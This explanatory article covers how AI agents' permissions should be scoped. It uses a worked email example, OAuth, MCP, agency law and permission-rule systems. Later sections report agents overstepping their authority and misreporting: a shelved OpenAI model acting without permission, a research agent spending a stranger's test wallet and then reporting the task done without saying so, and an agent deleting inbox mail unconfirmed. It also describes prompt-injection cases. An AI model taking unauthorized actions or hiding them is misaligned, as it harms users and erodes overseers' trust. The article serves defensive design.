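# Standing and one-time permissions for AI agents: when an earlier grant should not cover a new action

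## Access to a service and an instruction to act

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that chooses and carries out actions for a person. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things like search a folder, send a message, book a flight or pay a bill. Users give an agent two kinds of permission. They connect it to accounts and services, usually once, and the connection lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. They also tell it to do particular things, such as sending one file to one person. If the agent proposes an action that the user didn't have in mind when giving either permission, a person or a piece of software has to decide whether an earlier permission covers it.

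In March, Dana connects her mail and files to an assistant. In May she tells it to email a price list to Alice, and it does. In June the price list has changed, and the assistant proposes to email the revised list to Bob. The connection from March still works, so the assistant can send the email, but that doesn't settle whether Dana has authorized it.

### The parts between a person and an action

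*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when someone asks an agent to book a flight. The agent works out that it needs a reservation tool and the traveller's name and date of birth, draws up a plan, and then calls the tool with those details. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The call for Dana's message in May might look like `send_email(to="Alice", attachment="prices-may")`. The model only writes the call. The application that runs the agent, called the host, passes it on, but can first show Dana a permission prompt, a box that describes the action and asks for a yes or a no.

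The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting hosts to outside tools and data. The host requests a list of tools from a server, the model picks one, and the host sends the call. When the project released a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP leaves consent to the host. Its specification says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also that the protocol cannot enforce this. The "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's drafting convention only a "MUST" in capitals is binding. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the host show the arguments before sending it. A host could ask for consent to every call or to none and still exchange valid messages with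 the server.

For the mail account, a host commonly relies on OAuth, a standard for letting one application use part of a person's account at another company. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes OAuth as a way for a third-party application to get limited access by arranging an approval step between the account's owner and the service. In Dana's case, that step is a consent screen where her mail provider shows her which application is requesting access and to what. If she agrees, the provider issues the application an access token, a credential that the service checks before it accepts a request. A later draft of the standard, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), describes the token as representing access attributes such as scope and lifetime. Because the application uses the token instead of Dana's password, she can cut off one application without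 changing the password and cutting off all the others.

What the token allows depends on the scopes Dana agreed to. Google's published list for Gmail includes one scope described as "Send email on your behalf", another that lets an application view messages and settings, and a broader one that also lets it permanently delete all the user's mail. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. None of these scopes limits who can receive email, so an application with the sending scope can use the same token to write to Alice, Bob or everyone in the address book. Structured OAuth requests can carry finer limits.

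### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Everyday speech uses "permission" for nearly everything in this area. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, define four terms more strictly:

- **Authority** is the range of resources that someone may access and of effects that they may produce.
- A **permission** is a unit of policy, one specific operation or access that the rules allow.
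- A **grant** delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and the organization's own policy sets its outer bound.
- An **approval** is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

Dana has authority over her mailbox. She also has authority over who receives her employer's price lists, if company policy lets her send them outside the company. When, in May, she tells the assistant to send the list to Alice, she makes a grant. A rule in the host that lets the assistant call the mail tool with Alice's address is a permission. If the host shows her the finished message and she clicks yes, her click is an approval.

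A grant's scope consists of the resources and actions it applies to and the conditions under which it applies. (In OAuth, "scope" has a narrower meaning, a line of text that names a level of access to an account.) A grant covers a proposed action when the action falls entirely within its scope. An action that involves the right file but the wrong recipient, for instance, is not covered.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and those it is authorized to invoke. They also hold that a workflow needs a separate decision at each boundary it crosses, such as reading a record, passing it to an outside service for processing, and delivering the result to someone. Access to a document therefore need not include authority to send it anywhere. Dana's assistant can open the price list and everything else in the same folders because she connected her files in March, but that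 connection does not determine who may receive them.

### What Dana agreed to in March and in May

In March Dana let the assistant connect to her mail service. Her mail provider needed that permission because it has to know whose requests to accept. In May she decided whether a particular message should go to a particular person, and the assistant needed that separate decision before acting. Wu and colleagues distinguish install-time permissions, which people give before an application runs, from runtime permissions, which they give as it works. They think install-time permissions are a poor fit for most of what agents do, because nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, but that they could suit OAuth connections like the one Dana made in March.

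Dana's consent in March should not be read as covering the June email to Bob. If her provider is Gmail, she agreed to let the assistant "Send email on your behalf", which taken literally covers every message it might ever write, and Gmail will accept the June message if the token is valid. But on that reading, the assistant could have mailed the price list to anyone from March onward, and Dana's instruction in May added only a suggestion. The words "on your behalf" imply that she wants the message sent, and in March there was not yet a message she could have wanted to send.

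*Artificial Id* (2026), which considers agents that run continuously and pick their own next task, also holds that having a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorized a particular action. One also has to know which agent acted, what authority the user had delegated to it, and which part of that delegation covered the attempted action.

An instruction also does not give the assistant access. If Dana had disconnected her mailbox in April, the assistant could not have carried out her May instruction, even though it would have been just as clear. The May instruction also does not cover June, because she asked the assistant to send one list to Alice, and it has done so.

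If the assistant now emailed Bob without asking, that would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the person's instruction authorized. This can happen even when every technical check passes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents can respect permission boundaries and still exceed the scope of the task.

### Two distinctions and four combinations

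The difference between access and an instruction is separate from the difference between standing and one-time permissions, because access and instructions can each take either form. A standing permission covers repeated future actions without a new decision for each. A one-time permission covers one specified action, and that action uses it up.

| | Standing | One-time |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to a service** | A connected mailbox, open to any number of requests until the token expires or the owner revokes it | A single-use token, which the service accepts once |
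| **Instruction to act** | "Pay this invoice every month" | "Send this file to Alice" |

Dana's case is in the top left and bottom right corners. This arrangement is probably the usual one, which explains why people merge the two distinctions. The other two corners show that the distinctions are separate.

A single-use token limits how often the agent can use a service, but not necessarily what it can do there. A token for one email, for example, may let the agent send that email to anybody. Some designs also tie the credential to a particular action. Zhou and Zhang describe two: AIP, which uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific invocations, and SUDP, in which a custodian holds the user's credentials and executes only the operation that matches the one the user approved. Under a scheme like SUDP, the agent could not use the May approval to write to Bob. The approved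 operation includes the content of the instruction, so having access is nearly the same as having an instruction to act.

In the reverse case, a person tells the agent to "pay this invoice every month". This instruction settles in advance that the payments should happen, which access alone does not. The agent still needs access to the bank account each month, and the host could provide it with one lasting token or a new single-use token each time. *Artificial Id* calls this kind of arrangement standing delegation, which defines the scope within which the system may act without the user specifying each action. If Dana had said in May "send the list to Alice and Bob whenever it changes", her instruction would have covered the June message.

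### Grants for a session, and rules that always ask

A grant is standing if it covers more than one action, regardless of how long it lasts. An agent may use a one-time approval a week after receiving it, and a standing grant that lasts ten minutes may cover fifty deletions.

A session-long grant is a short-lived standing grant. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, distinguish one-off approval from broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, lists session memory as one place to keep such a grant. A grant kept there needs no file and disappears at restart.

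Sessions do not always end when users think they do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. In one, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, new sessions started without earlier permissions, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions when reopened. The researchers found no way to revoke folder access from within the app.

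*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a system in which people set "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting something. An "allow" rule is a standing grant, and a "never" rule is a standing refusal. An "ask" rule is harder to classify because it is a standing rule that grants nothing. It sends each matching action back to the person, and each yes is a one-time approval.

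*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. The platform always asks the user to confirm before an agent submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. Agents can edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without confirmation, but they always need it to write elsewhere in the home directory, because they could otherwise alter the configuration that holds their permissions.

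Many prompts also have a button, usually labeled "always allow", that turns an answer about one action into a standing grant. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats how broad this grant is and where it is saved as decisions that every designer of such a prompt has to make. If Dana had pressed the button in May, the host might have saved permission for any use of the mail tool, for any message to Alice, or only for that exact request. In the first case, the revised list would go to Bob in June without a prompt, although Dana believed she was answering a question about Alice.

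### When an earlier yes settles a new action

So the question in June is whether Dana has already agreed to something that covers the message to Bob, or whether the assistant has to ask her. The general question is when an earlier permission covers a new action.

An earlier grant has to cover some new actions. To carry out the May instruction, the assistant had to make several tool calls to find, open, attach and send the price list, but Dana had made only one decision. Zhou and Zhang argue that a new call doesn't need a new approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has made, and that systems should reuse approvals while their conditions hold.

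An "always" permission is inadequate too. Michael and Roesner criticize two research proposals that turn each choice a user makes at a prompt into a policy for later, with no way for the user to prevent or reverse the change. Such systems treat a one-time decision as applying in all future circumstances.

Software already decides whether an instruction to act also counts as permission, sometimes without telling the user. When Michael and Roesner used the Claude chatbot, each tool had three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and a draft does little harm, but the system appears to have treated their instruction as the approval that the setting required.

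A host can also err by asking when an earlier grant already covers the action, which wastes the person's time. In Yan's study, one group had to approve or refuse each of 18 agent actions in a simulated day, though only 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Outside a study, the person may be away from the screen, and then the work stops. Wu and colleagues regard constant interruption as incompatible with the automation agents are meant to provide, since a single request can draw on several pieces of the user's data. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode, it required approval for every action that came under a permissions policy, and they found no way to give approval in advance. Needless prompts also make necessary ones less useful, because people who see too many stop reading them, a problem known as prompt fatigue.

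The opposite error is to act when no grant covers the action. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. She had in effect stated an ask rule, but apparently only in the conversation, while the agent already had access to the mailbox. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access does not recall information that has reached its recipient. If Bob works for a competitor, he will still have Dana's prices even if she disconnects the assistant a minute after the message goes out.

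For a single action, then, the needless prompt is usually the less harmful mistake. Over hundreds of actions this is less clear, and designers look for ways to ask only where a mistake would be serious. MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools for this purpose. In a post on these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a host might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it as read-only, and ask for confirmation if it is marked "destructive". The hints help a host estimate how much damage an unauthorized call could do. But a hint is attached to the tool, so it is the same for the mail tool in May and in June and doesn't indicate whether Dana wants Bob to have the list.

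## Which further steps an instruction authorizes

Dana's instruction in May was to get Alice the price list. She left out nearly all the steps this required, such as searching the folder, choosing between two similar files, looking up Alice's address and writing a greeting. She would have been surprised if the assistant had asked her about most of these steps, but also if it had copied in Alice's manager, which she hadn't mentioned either. An instruction therefore authorizes some unstated steps but not others.

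### How the law of agency fills the gaps

Courts faced this problem long before software existed, because people sent others to do business for them. In the law of agency, the person who gives the instruction is the principal, and the person who carries it out is the agent. The standard American summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often cite it, though it isn't a statute.

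Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act that way, and the belief accords with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a teaching text, tells students to check that the belief is reasonable and that it rests on the principal's own manifestations. An agent who acts on a plausible rumour about what the principal wants would fail the second check.

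Under Section 2.02, the agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, and also "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) uses the usual terms, express authority for what the principal directly told the agent to do and implied authority for the necessary or incidental acts. For example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and an auctioneer hired to sell a collection of figurines may accept bids.

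The section also defines a reasonable reading. If the agent knows that the principal gives certain words a particular meaning, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context. If Dana always calls her wholesale list "the price list" and the assistant has a record of this, her instruction refers to the wholesale list, even if a stranger would have picked the retail one.

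Which further steps an instruction authorizes depends heavily on the task. In *Dye v. Tamko*, roofers bought and installed shingles for some homeowners, and the wrappers carried purchase terms with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that accepting the terms was incidental to the job, so the clause bound the homeowners. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes the comment the court cited, on section 2.02 of the Restatement, which says that a principal who wants something done presumably also wants the agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way".

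In the other case, described in Open Casebook, a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. Both agents accepted an arbitration clause, but the roofers could hardly buy the shingles without accepting the terms on the wrapper, while hospital admission has little to do with estate planning. A list of permitted kinds of action, such as "may accept terms", would not have distinguished the two cases. Implied authority can also work against the principal, as in the roofing case, where the homeowners went to court to escape the clause.

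By this test, finding Alice's address and attaching the file were incidental to Dana's instruction, but the June message to Bob is neither necessary nor incidental to it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The Restatement describes a relationship between persons. Section 1.01 requires the agent to consent to act, and later sections require the agent to be loyal, keep the principal's confidences and stay within actual authority. A human agent who ignores these duties can lose a job or face a lawsuit. A loose word like "reasonable" works tolerably well when the person applying it has something to lose. A language model has no job or savings to lose, so whoever builds or runs the assistant has to restrain it in some other way.

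A court also decides after the action, with evidence from both sides, and often has to settle who should bear a loss. If it finds that the agent lacked authority, it can refuse to enforce the contract. A host has to decide before it passes on the tool call, and a later ruling can't remove a price list from Bob's inbox. Section 2.01 concerns actions with legal consequences for the principal, so it is a poor guide for an assistant that only reads something private.

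It is also unclear whether a model believes anything in the sense the definition requires. Designers can avoid that question, and keep most of what is useful in the legal test, by asking whether a reasonable person with the same instruction and context would consider the step part of the job.

A harder problem is that the assistant receives Dana's instructions and everyone else's documents as text in the same stream. A language model can mistake a sentence in a supplier's brochure for an order from the boss, which a human assistant seldom does. The system around the model therefore needs to enforce the legal requirement that authority come from the principal's own words or conduct.

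### Settling a choice and widening the grant

Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant whose grant lets it send an approved summary to a business partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, and a document the assistant retrieves contains a request to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The assistant can rely on the directory because the grant left open who the contact was. Copying Bob would widen the grant, so the assistant needs approval from someone entitled to give it.

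Information can guide a choice without conferring authority, because knowing a fact doesn't entitle anyone to decide what to do about it. Whoever maintains the directory knows Alice's address, but Dana decides who gets her price list. When she wrote "Alice" instead of an address, she relied on the directory only for the address. The directory's accuracy matters because a wrong entry could send the message to the wrong place. But even if the directory is completely accurate and includes Bob's address, that is no reason to think Dana wants him to have the list.

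Whoever wrote the document may be right that Bob needs the prices, and that is a good reason for the assistant to ask Dana. But if the request itself counted as permission, anyone who could put text where the assistant would read it could use Dana's authority. Attackers already try this by planting instructions in web pages and emails, a technique called prompt injection. A system that checks who may widen the grant can refuse a planted request without detecting that it is malicious. It will also refuse an honest colleague's request until Dana agrees, but this is a minor drawback.

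A system that limits what a source can say must still check the source's authority. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaves no room for hidden instructions, but a "yes" from a source without authority to approve the release could still lead the system to send confidential data outside the organization.

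Dana can give a source that authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang's example is a workflow that accepts instructions from a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. A line on the list then counts as an instruction because someone with authority arranged for it to. A stray note in Dana's folder reading "copy Bob on price changes" is harder to classify. It is her instruction if she wrote it for the assistant, but not if she wrote it for a colleague two years ago or if someone else with access to the folder added it. The assistant may be unable to tell, in which case it should ask.

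The wording of the grant can also affect which steps it covers. Suppose the directory shows that Alice has left and Bob now has her job. If Dana said to send the list to "the partner's contact", Bob fits the description, so the grant covers sending it to him. If she said "Alice", sending it to Bob goes beyond the grant, even if it seems sensible.

### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

Even with the recipient fixed, an assistant can often reach the same result in several ways that require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the permissions compared before the agent settles on a plan. They state the condition as

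π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal and q is the required level of quality. Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that reach the goal at that quality, and π is one of them. A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires, and G is the set available under the current grant. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right, so a plan is ruled out if it requires even one permission outside the grant.

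Suppose Dana had asked the assistant in May to send Alice a one-page summary of the price list. The assistant could write it with software already on Dana's computer, or upload the whole list to an outside summarizing service. Her grant G permits the assistant to read the list, process it on her computer and send the summary to Alice.

| | Local plan | Upload plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions required, A(π)** | Read the list, process it on Dana's computer, send the summary to Alice | Read the list, disclose all of it to the outside service, send the summary to Alice |
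| **Within G?** | Yes | No, because G does not include the disclosure |
| **What Alice receives** | The summary | The same summary |
| **Who else receives the full list** | Nobody | The company that runs the service |

A prompt that showed Dana only the finished email would look the same under both plans. Checking that the agent holds no more permissions than its plan requires doesn't help either, because the upload plan does require the disclosure. Under the Restatement, an act has to be necessary or incidental to the principal's objective. The upload is necessary only to one way of reaching that objective, and the agent could avoid it by using the local software.

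Zhou and Zhang list three things a system can do when no adequate plan fits the grant: propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced outcome or seek clarification. Suppose Dana wants a chart that the local software can't draw. The assistant could ask whether it may upload the list, offer the summary without the chart, or ask how much the chart matters. It shouldn't set the quality level by itself. If it quietly decides that the summary must have a chart, it can rule out every modest plan and present the upload as unavoidable.

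The condition takes G as given, but an instruction in ordinary language must first be translated into a set of permissions, including implied ones. A mistake in that translation affects every comparison. The agent may also need to explore before it knows what each plan requires. To handle this, Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the user first allows limited exploration and the agent then looks for a plan within the existing grant. The agent would request any expansion of the grant separately.

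Several plans may meet the condition, which doesn't rank them. Zhou and Zhang would compare how much access and disclosure each plan involves, what it costs to run and how much effort it requires from the user. When no plan is clearly better, they would have the system set out the alternatives with their tradeoffs. For example, one plan may involve reading more of Dana's private files, while another involves showing an outsider material that is less sensitive.

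### Steps that would merely be useful

In Yan's simulated day, which included an airport trip, the assistant proposed to phone the airport to confirm a flight, read recent bank transactions for a trip budget, and permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan counts all three as overreach because the assigned task required none of them. These examples challenge a more generous view, that an instruction authorizes any step that helps with the task because the person would presumably welcome the help.

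The phone call is the hardest case to decide. Checking that a flight is on time is an ordinary part of getting someone to the airport, and a human assistant might well call without hesitating. The call also commits the traveller to nothing. But the assistant could often check a public page instead, without giving anyone the traveller's details. If no such page were available, the Restatement's test would arguably favour the call, and Yan's classification, which follows the assigned task, would look strict. Under each of the three permission designs, at least 84% of the participants who saw the proposal approved it. This shows that people often want the call made, which supports reading similar instructions more broadly, but it doesn't prove that the original instruction included the call.

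Reading the bank records is easier to reject. Yan calls this data overreach, as distinct from action overreach such as the phone call. Recent transactions would help with a budget, but they may also reveal medical bills, donations and debts. They also don't show how much the person is willing to spend on this trip, which is the figure the assistant most needs and could get by asking one question. If the person had said "work out from my accounts what I can afford", the instruction would have expressly covered reading the records.

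The assistant can establish that the timesheet is old, but whether anyone still needs it depends on things the file may not show, such as a pay dispute or a record-retention rule. If the assistant permanently deletes a file that someone needs, the mistake can't be undone. If the person had asked for a tidy folder, moving the file to an archive would achieve most of that and could be reversed. Without a request to tidy up, the assistant would need some other basis even for moving the file.

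Usefulness also sets no obvious limit on further steps. An assistant might improve a budget by reading the person's private messages about holidays, and then the messages of the friends who are coming along. A step's usefulness is relevant to whether the person wants it, and an instruction seldom covers a step that helps with nothing. But the assistant judges usefulness from the information it has, and the person may have reasons for refusing that are not in the files.

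### The case for latitude

People delegate work partly to avoid specifying every step. Requiring explicit permission for each one would make an agent slower than doing the job by hand, and would be stricter than the law is with human agents. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

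OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what people intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI made the change because models that follow instructions literally fail in situations nobody foresaw. The company also considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what the user really wants.

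An agent can read an instruction for its purpose and still observe firm limits, and the new Model Spec contains examples of both. In one, described by Clubic, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It may then make bookings within those limits but must not exceed them, even to serve the user's interests. In another, the user wants a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but customer service waives it only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

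*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that the revised Model Spec tells the model to check with the user about new opportunities they might want. It also notes that control of side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this part also gained clearer guidance on authorization.

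This division seems right. The agent can choose the means within a boundary that the person sets and can move. Someone tired of questions about phone calls can say "make whatever calls the trip needs". The drawback is that people who haven't said anything like this will sometimes have to approve a harmless call that they would have been happy for the agent to make without asking.

### Models that exceed their authorized scope

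CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. In September 2026 the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over this problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it told users what work it had done.

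Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain described the balance between staying in scope and pushing through obstacles as difficult. The same difficulty affects the case for giving agents latitude, since users want an agent to persist unless the obstacle is a missing permission. The press accounts give no figures for how often the model overstepped.

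Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the related GPT-6 Astra in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

A more detailed case became public in October. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, which involved putting programs on a test network that charges a fee in test currency. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company hadn't given the model a funded wallet or permission to pay from other accounts. The model searched for accounts it could open, found one with enough test currency and spent from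 it.

The model's reasoning log includes a passage on whether it had permission. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model judged the spending acceptable because the account's recovery phrase was public and the tokens had no real-world value. OpenAI concluded that a model may act on its own estimate of the harm when what it needs is the owner's consent. The model reported the task complete without saying whose funds it had used. The incident happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September.

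The harm was probably slight, since the test currency is worthless outside testing. But the wallet still belonged to a stranger, so OpenAI couldn't have given permission to spend from it. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the model's plan required a permission outside G. This happened during internal training, so perhaps nobody was available to answer a question, but the model could still have stopped and reported that it needed a funded wallet.

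## Writing limits on resource and action

A host can check a tool call against a grant only if the grant is specific enough. "Use my mail" leaves nearly every choice to the assistant, while "send this file to this address once, by Friday" leaves very few.

### The fields of a scope

A full scope has about ten fields. The table shows how a careful version of Dana's May grant would fill in each field, and what she leaves open if she omits it.

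| Field | Dana's grant in May | Left open if she omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The assistant she connected in March | Any program that can reach the mail tool may use the grant |
| **Action** | Send | Reading, deleting, setting up automatic forwarding |
| **Resource** | Her work mailbox | Sending from her private or a shared account |
| **Recipient** | alice@partner.example | Anyone |
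| **Data** | The file `prices-may` | Any file or text the assistant can read |
| **Amount** | One attachment and a short note | A whole folder in one message or, for a payment, any sum |
| **Number of uses** | One | Repeats, including accidental ones |
| **Expiry** | 5 pm on Friday 15 May | Use months later |
| **Conditions** | The file hasn't changed since her instruction | Sending a list that someone has since altered |
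| **Delegation** | None | Passing the task to another agent, along with the access |

The resource is easy to confuse with the data. When the assistant sends a message, the resource is the mailbox it uses and the data is what the message contains. If Dana limits the mailbox but not the data, the assistant can still send out her cost calculations from the right account.

A payment permission also needs to limit both the amount and the number of uses. Otherwise, an agent permitted to "pay up to $50" could do so any number of times, and one permitted to "make one payment" could spend any amount.

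Few grants need all ten fields. An assistant that checks the weather hardly needs an expiry date. But an omitted field usually means "any", so Dana should fill in the fields where a wrong value could do harm. Some fields can also go into the credential, for instance through RFC 9396, an OAuth extension.

### Narrowing "may use Dana's mail"

Dana could arrive at her May grant by starting from a loose phrase and asking at each stage what it still permits.

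1. **"The assistant may use Dana's mail."** It may read, send and delete messages and change the account's settings.
2. **"The assistant may send email from Dana's work account."** This removes reading, deleting and her private account. The assistant can still write to anyone about anything.
3. **"It may send email from that account to alice@partner.example."** An address prevents a mix-up with another Alice. The assistant can still attach any file it can open.
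4. **"It may send her the file `prices-may`, with no other attachment and nobody copied."** It can still send the file every day for a year.
5. **"It may do this once, by 5 pm on Friday 15 May."** The file may change before then, and the assistant may hand the job to another agent.
6. **"If the file changes first, it must ask. It may not pass the task on."**

The resulting grant lets the assistant send Alice one price list by Friday. Taken literally, it doesn't let the assistant open the folder that contains the list. Dana's instruction implies that step, but a host that blocks everything outside the written scope would block it. The grant therefore needs a second line, such as "until the message is sent, the assistant may read files in the price-list folder".

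The short note is harder to limit than the recipient. A host can easily compare an address with `alice@partner.example`, but it can't use a simple comparison to tell whether the note reveals next month's discount. Dana could supply fixed wording or read the note before it is sent.

### A standing rule for a recurring task

Suppose Dana wants the list to go out every month without further instructions. A sound standing rule might read:

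> From June to December 2026, on the first working day of each month, the assistant may email the newest file in "Published prices" to each address on Dana's customer list. It may send one message per address per month, with a fixed covering note and no other attachment. Only Dana may edit the list or add files to the folder. If any price has changed by more than 10% since the previous month, the assistant must ask before sending. It may not pass the task to another agent.

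The May grant names one file and one address. Because next month's file doesn't exist yet, the standing rule refers to a folder and a customer list instead. Its limits depend on Dana's control over both. If the assistant could add addresses to the list, it could widen its own grant. The June message to Bob needs no new decision under this rule if Dana has put his address on the list and the message meets the other terms.

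A mistake in the standing rule could reach every customer for seven months, while a mistake in the May grant affects only one message. The standing rule therefore has an end date, a monthly limit and a condition that returns the decision to Dana. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but it would catch a misplaced decimal point.

A looser rule, such as "send customers the price list when appropriate", would be shorter and more convenient, but it would leave the assistant to decide when sending the list is appropriate, which Dana wrote the rule to settle.

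### Allow, ask and deny rules

Agent products usually express such limits as short rules that the host checks before each tool call. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes allow, ask and deny rules, which correspond to the "allow", "ask" and "never" settings that Yan tested. Each rule is a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(git log *)` applies to Bash, the tool that runs typed commands, and matches any command that starts with "git log". A rule can't include an expiry date or a number of uses.

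Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands to Amazon's cloud service, an employee can't make an exception for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is stored there.

*Permissions*, the software company Docker's documentation of its own agent permissions, gives a different order: deny, allow, ask. Suppose Dana had one rule to ask before any email and another to allow email to Alice. Claude Code would still prompt her before emailing Alice, but under Docker's order the message would go out without a prompt. Now suppose she allowed all email but wanted to be asked about attachments. Claude Code would prompt her before sending one, but under Docker's order the allow rule would match first and the ask rule would never take effect.

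Docker's order makes exceptions easier to write. Claude Code's order is safer because its typical error is an unnecessary prompt, which Dana will notice and can correct. She would not notice an ask rule that never takes effect.

Systems also differ in what they do when no rule matches. The table includes two research systems: Progent, which has its own rule language, and a program by Yan that sits between an agent and its tools.

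| | If several rules match | If none matches |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Deny, then ask, then allow | Depends on the mode. Manual mode generally asks, except about reading, and auto mode leaves the decision to a model |
| **Docker** | Deny, then allow, then ask | Depends on the session's safety mode |
| **Progent** | Forbid, then allow | Blocks the call |
| **Yan's program** | The most restrictive rule | Asks |

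When a call matches no rule, it makes sense to block it if the agent is working unattended and to ask the user if they are at the screen. If unmatched calls run by default, the rules protect only against dangers that someone anticipated.

Rules written by different people can also conflict. In Claude Code, a company's administrators can install managed settings, and a lower-level setting cannot allow what a higher level denies. A lower-level deny rule also overrides a higher-level allow rule, so an employee's own deny rule overrides an allow rule in a shared project. However, on a machine without managed settings or a company login, a user-installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

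### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules apply to a tool's arguments as well as its name. In a simplified form of their notation, the May grant might look like this:

`allow send_email when { to == "alice@partner.example" and attachment == "prices-may" }`

When the agent proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. It inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. It can then end the run, leave the next step to the user, or send the agent an error message so that it can try another way. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result because the check doesn't use a language model.

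The rule above sets no condition on `cc`, so if the mail tool accepts that argument, the assistant can copy Bob on the message to Alice and still comply. Progent's conditions refer only to the call's arguments, so they can't express "once" or "by Friday". Something outside the rule has to remove it after the message is sent.

Few people would write such rules for every task, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. One of the emails contains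 a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows sending email, and the agent finishes the summary.

A drafting model can itself fall for a planted instruction, so Progent checks every revision. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A revision from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

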